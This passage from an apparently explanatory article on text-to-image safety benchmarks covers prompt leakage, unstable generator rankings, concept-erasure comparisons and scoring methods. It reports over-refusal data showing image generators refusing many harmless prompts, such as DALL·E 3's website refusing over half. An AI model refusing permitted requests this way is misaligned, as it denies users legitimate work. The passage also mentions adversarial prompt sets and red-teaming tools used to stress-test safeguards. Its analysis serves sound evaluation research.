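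Benchmark builders can remove some of the errors they inherit. Jin and colleagues had people relabel every prompt they reused, so JailbreakDiffBench doesn't repeat I2P's category labels. GPT-4o also reworded prompts for T2I-RiskyPrompt, but a scene from I2P may remain, and a search for copied text would miss it.

### Gallery pictures in training data

Gallery prompts have been used to train tools that write test prompts. According to Bavalatti and colleagues, ART uses two language models trained on unsafe pictures and their prompts, collected from public prompt websites. ART's prompts are new, but the models that write them learned from the same kind of material as I2P.

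The judge that scores a benchmark's images can also be used to filter training data. Q16 scored the images for I2P, and it had also been used to mark possibly inappropriate images in LAION-5B, the dataset behind Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's makers kept the marked images, so the marking had no effect on the first versions. But if a developer removes everything Q16 flags and then tests the new generator with Q16, the result will look too good. The images that Q16 overlooked are still in the training data, and Q16 will probably overlook similar ones in the test. For example, Q16 misses most explicit pornography, so a generator could produce a lot of it and still score well.

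Test prompts could plausibly enter a generator's training data through online galleries, but this is harder to document. Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't have learned from I2P's prompts, because people wrote them for Stable Diffusion after its training data had been collected. Later generators could have, since I2P became public in December 2022 and its entries link to Lexica pages that show each prompt next to its picture. A program that collects captioned images from the web could easily pick up both.

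This kind of leakage could make a generator look worse. If a gallery shows the pupil's request for a film detective next to a picture of him smoking, a generator trained on that pair becomes more likely to add the cigarette when a tester enters the same request. If the developers of a safety method train the generator on the prompt with a smoke-free picture, it becomes less likely to add one. Neither change need affect how the generator handles a different request, such as one for a jazz musician outside a club. A generator could also go through both kinds of training and score normally because the two errors happen to cancel out.

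### How to measure the overlap

It is unclear whether anyone has measured how many benchmark prompts appear in a generator's training captions. The simplest way would be to count exact matches, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. This would miss reworded prompts, and it requires access to the captions, which companies seldom grant.

A search for near duplicates would compare embeddings, much as Zhang and colleagues did within their own collection. Stock phrases such as "highly detailed" will produce some matches by chance, so the search also needs a control group of prompts written after the training data was collected. If 10% of the old prompts and 4% of the new ones have a close match, only the six-point difference suggests leakage. Some developers have a model rewrite the captions before training, in which case searching the text would not work. The tester would then have to look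 for the pictures, and I2P's links to Lexica would help.

None of these searches shows whether the overlap changed the score. For this, the tester could collect new prompts in the same way as the old ones and run both sets on the generator and on a reference generator that can't have seen either. If $R$ is the unsafe rate, the estimated effect of leakage is

$$\big(R^{\text{old}} - R^{\text{new}}\big)_{\text{tested}} - \big(R^{\text{old}} - R^{\text{new}}\big)_{\text{reference}}.$$

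Suppose the tested generator scores 30% on the old prompts and 22% on the new ones, while the reference scores 36% and 34%. The estimated effect is 8 − 2 = 6 points. With 1,000 prompts in each set and one image per prompt, the standard error would be almost three points, so even an effect of this size would be barely detectable. With 5,000 per set, it would fall to 1.3 points.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 would be a poor reference for I2P. I2P collects prompts that led Stable Diffusion to produce pictures matching a search for something unpleasant, so its prompts would be unusually effective on that generator even without leakage.

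### Private and renewed test sets

A private test set prevents the most direct kind of leakage, because developers can't train on prompts they have never seen. But it also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in the set. Jin and colleagues could show how poorly I2P's labels fit the wording of its prompts only because those prompts were public. A private set may not stay private, since testing a commercial product means sending the prompts to the company that runs it.

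As a compromise, benchmark developers could divide a new collection at random, publish one half and keep the other private. Outsiders could inspect the public half, and because the halves are alike, a clear difference between a generator's scores on them would be evidence of leakage. With 2,000 prompts in each half and an unsafe rate around 30%, a gap of more than about three percentage points would be unlikely by chance. The comparison would not reveal the problem with Latent Guard, though, because a defense that has learned the style of a collection does equally well on both halves.

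Quaye and colleagues divided Adversarial Nibbler into development, training and test portions but published all three. The labels help developers who want to keep training and test data separate, but others can still train on everything. Dividing the prompts by author would also matter, because one volunteer wrote more than a third of the first-round submissions. If that volunteer's prompts are in both the training and test portions, a filter can score well by learning their habits.

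*JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark for language models, marks every item that comes from an older collection, so a tester who has trained a model on that collection can leave those items out. Collections for image generators could easily do the same. The benchmark's items don't change, which makes results from different years comparable, but its documentation warns against testing a defense only on the saved attack prompts.

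Jin and colleagues say they update JailbreakDiffBench continuously, and they run a leaderboard to which others can submit new sets of adversarial prompts. Frequent updates give developers less time to train on the prompts, but they make scores from different dates hard to compare. If one defense lets through 12% of the prompts in spring and another lets through 9% in autumn, the second defense may be better, or the autumn prompts may be easier to block.

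Numbered versions and a fixed core of prompts would solve part of this problem. Testers could also use each new version to retest old defenses that they can still download. They can't retest a commercial product that its maker has since replaced, so they can compare its old score with newer ones only on the prompts that the old and new benchmark versions share, which developers have had the longest time to train on.

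## How the order of generators changes with the benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested eight downloadable generators on T2I-RiskyPrompt and reported results separately for 14 kinds of harm. The table shows two of these, explicit pornography and weapons. Each score is the share of prompts for which at least one of two images was risky, and rank 1 is the riskiest generator.

| Generator | Pornography | Rank | Weapons | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
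|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | 0.976 | 1 | 0.846 | 7 | 36 |
| Janus Pro | 0.974 | 2 | 0.965 | 2 | 0 |
| FLUX | 0.955 | 3 | 0.936 | 5 | 4 |
| SD3 | 0.834 | 4 | 0.950 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| HiDream | 0.781 | 5 | 0.971 | 1 | 16 |
| CogView4 | 0.760 | 6 | 0.950 | 3.5 | 6.25 |
| SDXL | 0.707 | 7 | 0.830 | 8 | 1 |
| PixArt | 0.208 | 8 | 0.928 | 6 | 4 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the riskiest of the eight for pornography and the second safest for weapons. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between a generator's two ranks and $n$ is the number of generators, the correlation is

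$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 67.5}{8 \times 63} \approx 0.20.$$

The formula is exact only when there are no ties, and SD3 and CogView4 tie on weapons. Correcting for the tie gives 0.19. Two unrelated orders of eight generators would often agree this well by chance, so the order for pornography barely helps predict the order for weapons.

A benchmark that covers both harms mixes the two scores in proportion to its prompts. If 80% of the prompts are about pornography and 20% about weapons, SD 1.4 scores

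$$0.8 \times 0.976 + 0.2 \times 0.846 = 0.95,$$

and HiDream scores 0.82. With the shares reversed, HiDream scores 0.93 and SD 1.4 scores 0.87. The two change places when pornography makes up 39% of the prompts. Few collections choose this share deliberately. In I2P, for example, the number of search keywords limited the size of each category.

PixArt is an even more extreme case, by far the safest of the eight generators for explicit pornography but the riskiest for "other disturbing content", at 0.928. Its pictures often didn't match the explicit prompts, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its developers built in a safeguard against pornography alone. Training data with little nudity could have the same effect. Either way, a benchmark of mostly sexual prompts would make PixArt look much safer than it is for other harms.

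### Eight generators on six lists

Zhang and colleagues tested how effective prompts were by using the same generators and judges on six prompt lists, so their results let us compare whole benchmarks. The next table ranks the eight generators by the share of images flagged as unsafe. The last row gives each list's rank correlation with I2P.

| Generator | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | SafeSora | T2VSafetyBench | T2ISafety | T2I-RiskyPrompt |
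|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus Pro | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SD 1.4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| PixArt | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| SD3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| SDXL | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| CogView4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| FLUX | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| HiDream | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Correlation with I2P | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.10 |

I2P and Unsafe Diffusion rank the generators in almost the same order, but this agreement is weak evidence for the order because most of the prompts used here from both benchmarks came from the same gallery. T2I-RiskyPrompt produces a very different order. SD 1.4 is second riskiest on I2P but second safest on T2I-RiskyPrompt, probably because the rewriting and filtering of T2I-RiskyPrompt's prompts favored requests that newer generators can draw.

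Some of the ranks mean little because the generators' results are so close. On I2P, the classifiers flagged 33.6% of SD 1.4's images and 33.4% of PixArt's, and a different random seed could reverse that order. Janus Pro's first place is more secure because it leads on every list, usually by a wide margin.

### A trend across 17 generators

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues ranked generators by release date to see whether newer ones are less safe. They tested 17 downloadable generators on 10,000 prompts, with 1,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 for each of nine harms. The share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points per year. The rank correlation between release date and unsafe rate was 0.58, which is unlikely to be due to chance but allows many exceptions.

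The trend depends on the type of harm. Hate and self-harm rose most steeply, while nudity stayed flat. Most papers on concept erasure use I2P to test only for nudity, and such a test would have found no trend.

Friedrich and colleagues point out that more capable and realistic generators can have higher unsafe rates even if their safeguards are no weaker, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that developers have become less careful. They found some evidence for this when they briefly trained one of their own models on about 3,100 attractive pictures that four classifiers all labeled safe. The model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The trend was also measured with a single judge, LlavaGuard. If LlavaGuard recognizes harm more easily in realistic pictures, it will make newer generators look worse.

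The main experiment avoids most of these problems by comparing versions of one generator that differ only in their training data. The table shows the share of unsafe images for the four versions trained on about eight million images or more.

| Unsafe images in training data | Harmless prompts | Prompts aimed at unsafe content | All 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
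| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% |

Training on more unsafe images raised the rate of unsafe images only on prompts aimed at unsafe content. On harmless prompts, the version with the cleanest training data had the highest rate (12 images out of 1,000) and the version with the most unsafe data had the lowest (5 out of 1,000), but this difference could easily be chance. A benchmark of ordinary requests would have shown no clear difference between the four versions.

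Four judges agreed on the order of the versions, although their rates differed by a factor of about two. In a related test of six versions, which combined three text encoders with two of the datasets, all four judges again gave the same order, apart from one tie.

This is strong evidence about these models, but it doesn't show that judges would agree as well about 17 different generators. The versions share a design, so their pictures probably look alike and each judge probably makes similar errors on all of them. With different generators, a judge can miss far more unsafe images from one than from another, as OpenAI's moderation service did in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' comparison.

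Friedrich and colleagues also checked how much chance affects training. They trained the 0% and 1.2% versions five times each with different random seeds, then tested each copy with five image-generation seeds. Every rate for the 0% version (11.4% to 20.1%) was below every rate for the 1.2% version (20.6% to 22.9%). In both published grids, the first row and first column are identical, so some values seem to have been copied and there may be fewer than 25 separate measurements per version.

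The wide range for the 0% version shows that comparing two training methods by training one model with each can be unreliable. The range matters less for a ranking of released generators, because every user gets the same trained copy.

### Erasure methods change places too

Defenses also change rank with the type of prompt. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested concept-erasure methods with prompts that name the erased concept and with prompts that only describe it. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions. The table shows the results on SD 1.4 for I2P's seven categories of harm. Each score is the share of images in which classifiers did not find the concept, so a higher score means better erasure.

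| Method | Concept named | Synonym | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 56.7% | 75.3% | 60.6% |
| CA | 59.5% | 68.3% | 77.9% | 66.0% |
| ESD | 80.5% | 80.5% | 83.0% | 70.7% |
| UCE | 62.4% | 58.2% | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| MACE | 81.4% | 68.3% | 79.1% | 65.5% |

MACE is the best of the four methods when the prompt names the concept and the worst when the prompt describes it at length. It is last by only half a point, which is too little to matter with five long descriptions per category. It falls behind ESD more clearly. The two are nearly equal on names, but ESD leads by 12 points on synonyms and five on long descriptions.

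The unedited generator's scores are needed to interpret the others. The concept counted as "erased" in 60.6% of its images from long descriptions, presumably because it often failed to connect the description to the concept. MACE scores 34 points higher than the unedited generator on names but only five points higher on long descriptions. For ESD, the gains are 33 and 10 points.

For everyday objects, UCE instead overtakes MACE when the prompts are long descriptions. MACE removes 98.6% of objects that are named directly and UCE removes 82.6%, but on long descriptions UCE removes 73.8% and MACE 70.5%. Wei and colleagues write that ESD and UCE do best on indirect prompts for objects, but their table shows ESD well behind MACE on all three kinds of prompt.

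Zhang and colleagues found that the best defense also depends on the harm. Among nine defenses for SD 1.4, TRCE worked well against pornography and copyrighted characters, MACE and AlignGuard were more reliable against more varied harms such as violence, and SPEED removed political figures with little damage to other images.

Adversarial prompts change the order of the methods again. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that runs 12 erasure methods through the same tests. The nudity results are public on eval-learn's *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard*. The table shows eight of the methods. The first three columns give the share of images that were still unsafe, and the CLIP score measures how well images match harmless captions.

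| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score | Overall place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0% | 0% | 8% | 25.5 | 1 |
| MACE | 4% | 0% | 8% | 26.4 | 2 |
| SLD | 2% | 0% | 0% | 25.8 | 3 |
| UCE | 6% | 10% | 8% | 27.2 | 4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 6% | 0% | 25% | 25.8 | 5 |
| ESD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21.4 | 9 |
| TraSCE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7 | 11 |
| Concept Steerers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15.6 | 12 |

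UCE and AdvUnlearn tie on I2P's ordinary prompts, but AdvUnlearn does better on Ring-A-Bell and UCE does better on MMA-Diffusion. However, every score on the leaderboard is consistent with a test of only 50 images for I2P, 10 for Ring-A-Bell and 12 for MMA-Diffusion. If those were the sample sizes, the two methods differ by one image on Ring-A-Bell and two on MMA-Diffusion. Even a method with a perfect result on 12 prompts could still have a true failure rate of up to 22%.

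The same method can also score very differently on benchmarks with the same name. On this leaderboard, ESD has a rate of 0% on MMA-Diffusion, but *TEA* found nudity in 45.6% of ESD's images. SLD ranks third here, but *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that it produced unsafe images in most of its tests. Different settings are one likely reason. ESD's low CLIP score suggests that the leaderboard used an unusually destructive version of it, and Mansi and colleagues ran SLD on a specially adjusted version of Stable Diffusion.

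### When harmless requests count

ESD, TraSCE and Concept Steerers have perfect scores on all three lists of unsafe prompts, yet they are near the bottom of the leaderboard. The overall score combines safety $S$ with image quality $Q$:

$$\text{score} = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)Q.$$

The leaderboard averages the results for $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. SSD ranks first when safety has the larger weight, and MACE ranks first when safety has the smaller weight. If the methods were ranked only on the three lists of unsafe prompts, the three that do the most damage to ordinary pictures would tie for first.

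A benchmark with only unsafe prompts can't measure this damage. If the school service that bans pictures of smoking refused every request, its unsafe rate would be zero, the best possible result, but nobody could use it to make a "no smoking" sign or anything else. For any system, an additional refusal can lower the unsafe rate but never raise it. The benchmark also needs harmless prompts so that unnecessary refusals count against a system.

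*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky. The researchers started from harmless questions that language models tend to refuse, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash turn most of them into image requests in nine categories. For two categories, violence and discrimination, Gemini wrote new prompts. It then removed prompts that seemed harmful, and people checked samples of its decisions. Finally, the researchers kept the prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused. Gemini also rewrote a sample of 1,800 into harmful versions, of which 1,785 remained after checks.

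The table shows the results for five systems of that time. A response to a harmful prompt counted as safe if the system refused or if at least two of three judges considered the picture harmless. The last column is the average of the share of harmful prompts that got a safe response and the share of harmless prompts that the system accepted.

| System | Harmful prompts: safe response | Harmless prompts: refused | Average of both |
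|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, website | 82.5% | 51.7% | 65.4 |
| DALL·E 3, developer interface | 67.4% | 18.5% | 74.5 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62.2% | 35.9% | 63.2 |
| Imagen 3 | 57.5% | 29.1% | 64.2 |
| SD3.5 Large with image filter | 19.5% | 2.0% | 58.8 |

On harmful prompts alone, the DALL·E 3 website is clearly the safest. The developer interface ranks first when the scores on harmful and harmless prompts are averaged, because the website refused more than half of the harmless prompts. A system that refused everything would score 100 on the harmful prompts but average 50. The website, Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro have such similar averages that their order could be due to chance.

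A school might reasonably give safety more weight than an equal share. The website regains first place if safety makes up more than 69% of the score, and SD3.5 Large comes first if safety makes up less than 26%. But no weighting puts Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro ahead of the developer interface, which did better than either of them on both harmful and harmless prompts.

This also qualifies Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that safety and usefulness involve a fundamental trade-off. They report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safe responses and refusals of harmless prompts, but the correlation is only 0.70 for the averages of the five systems in the table, and the developer interface shows that a system can improve in both safety and usefulness. Some systems even refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. In the category of illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless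 prompts and 58.4% of the harmful ones, and the DALL·E 3 website showed the same pattern.

The harmless prompts are imperfect controls. The judges found harmful content in 5% to 11% of cases on average, and in about a fifth or more of the copyright cases for three of the systems, so some of the refusals may have been justified. Chameleon also helped choose the prompts, which could favor systems that refuse different things than it does. Because every prompt was chosen to look risky, the refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would experience.

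How often a generator refuses is a poor guide to how harmful its pictures are. On FVH-Bench, which uses prompts for things such as forged records, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT Image 2 refused the most prompts (5.4%) and Wan 2.7 Image the fewest (0.5%). But 95% of GPT Image 2's pictures were rated above 4 out of 5 for how fully they carried out the harmful request, compared with 17% of Wan 2.7 Image's. GPT Image 2 would therefore rank as the safest of the 11 generators by refusals and the riskiest by these ratings.

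### What a ranking should report

A ranking should give the results for each harm separately, along with the number of prompts, so that readers can apply their own weights, as in the example of pornography and weapons. Anyone who also publishes an overall score should explain why they chose its weights and test whether other plausible weights change the order.

The results also need margins of error that reflect the number of prompts as well as the number of images. Friedrich and colleagues made 16 images from each of 256 prompts and reported an unsafe rate of 15.6%, plus or minus 1.1 points. That margin was calculated as if all 4,096 images were independent. But 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe image and 2% always did, so images from the same prompt are far from independent. If the rate is used as an estimate for other prompts of the same kind, the margin should be at least 2.5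 points.

When two generators receive the same $n$ prompts, a tester can compare them prompt by prompt. If $D_i$ is the difference between their shares of unsafe images on prompt $i$, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } D_1, \dots, D_n}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

To check how stable a whole ranking is, the tester can draw thousands of new lists at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and rank the generators on each. If a generator places anywhere from second to fifth, the results should give that range, not just "third".

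Several judges should score the same images, and the report should give the order of generators under each judge. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark of image generators' world knowledge, does this for ten generators and also runs its original judge a second time. The first two places never changed, but Qwen Image 2.0 moved from fifth to third when the same judge scored the images again. The judges should also be of different kinds, since similar ones may make the same errors. For example, Janus Pro came first on all six lists when Q16 and a single pornography detector did the scoring. It came fourth in T2I-RiskyPrompt's main test, which used a different judge and all 14 harms. People should also check a sample of images from every generator.

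Testers should report two scores for generators they can download, one with filters and one without. When Zhang and colleagues added a pornography filter for images to SD 1.4, the model's score for explicit pornography fell from 0.976 to 0.172, below even that of the unfiltered PixArt. Its score for weapons hardly changed, falling from 0.846 to 0.816. Comparing a bare model with a commercial product would therefore often measure the effect of filters. Testers should report refusals in a separate column for products whose filters they can't switch off.

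Finally, every system should receive harmless prompts. According to *InGuard*, most image-safety benchmarks publish only risky ones. Six-CD also includes ordinary captions and risky prompts with the unwanted concept deleted, but neither was designed to test cases near the boundary. A good set of controls would include everyday requests, to measure how often a system refuses ordinary users, and harmless prompts that closely resemble the unsafe ones, such as the "no smoking" sign, to test whether it can tell the two apart.
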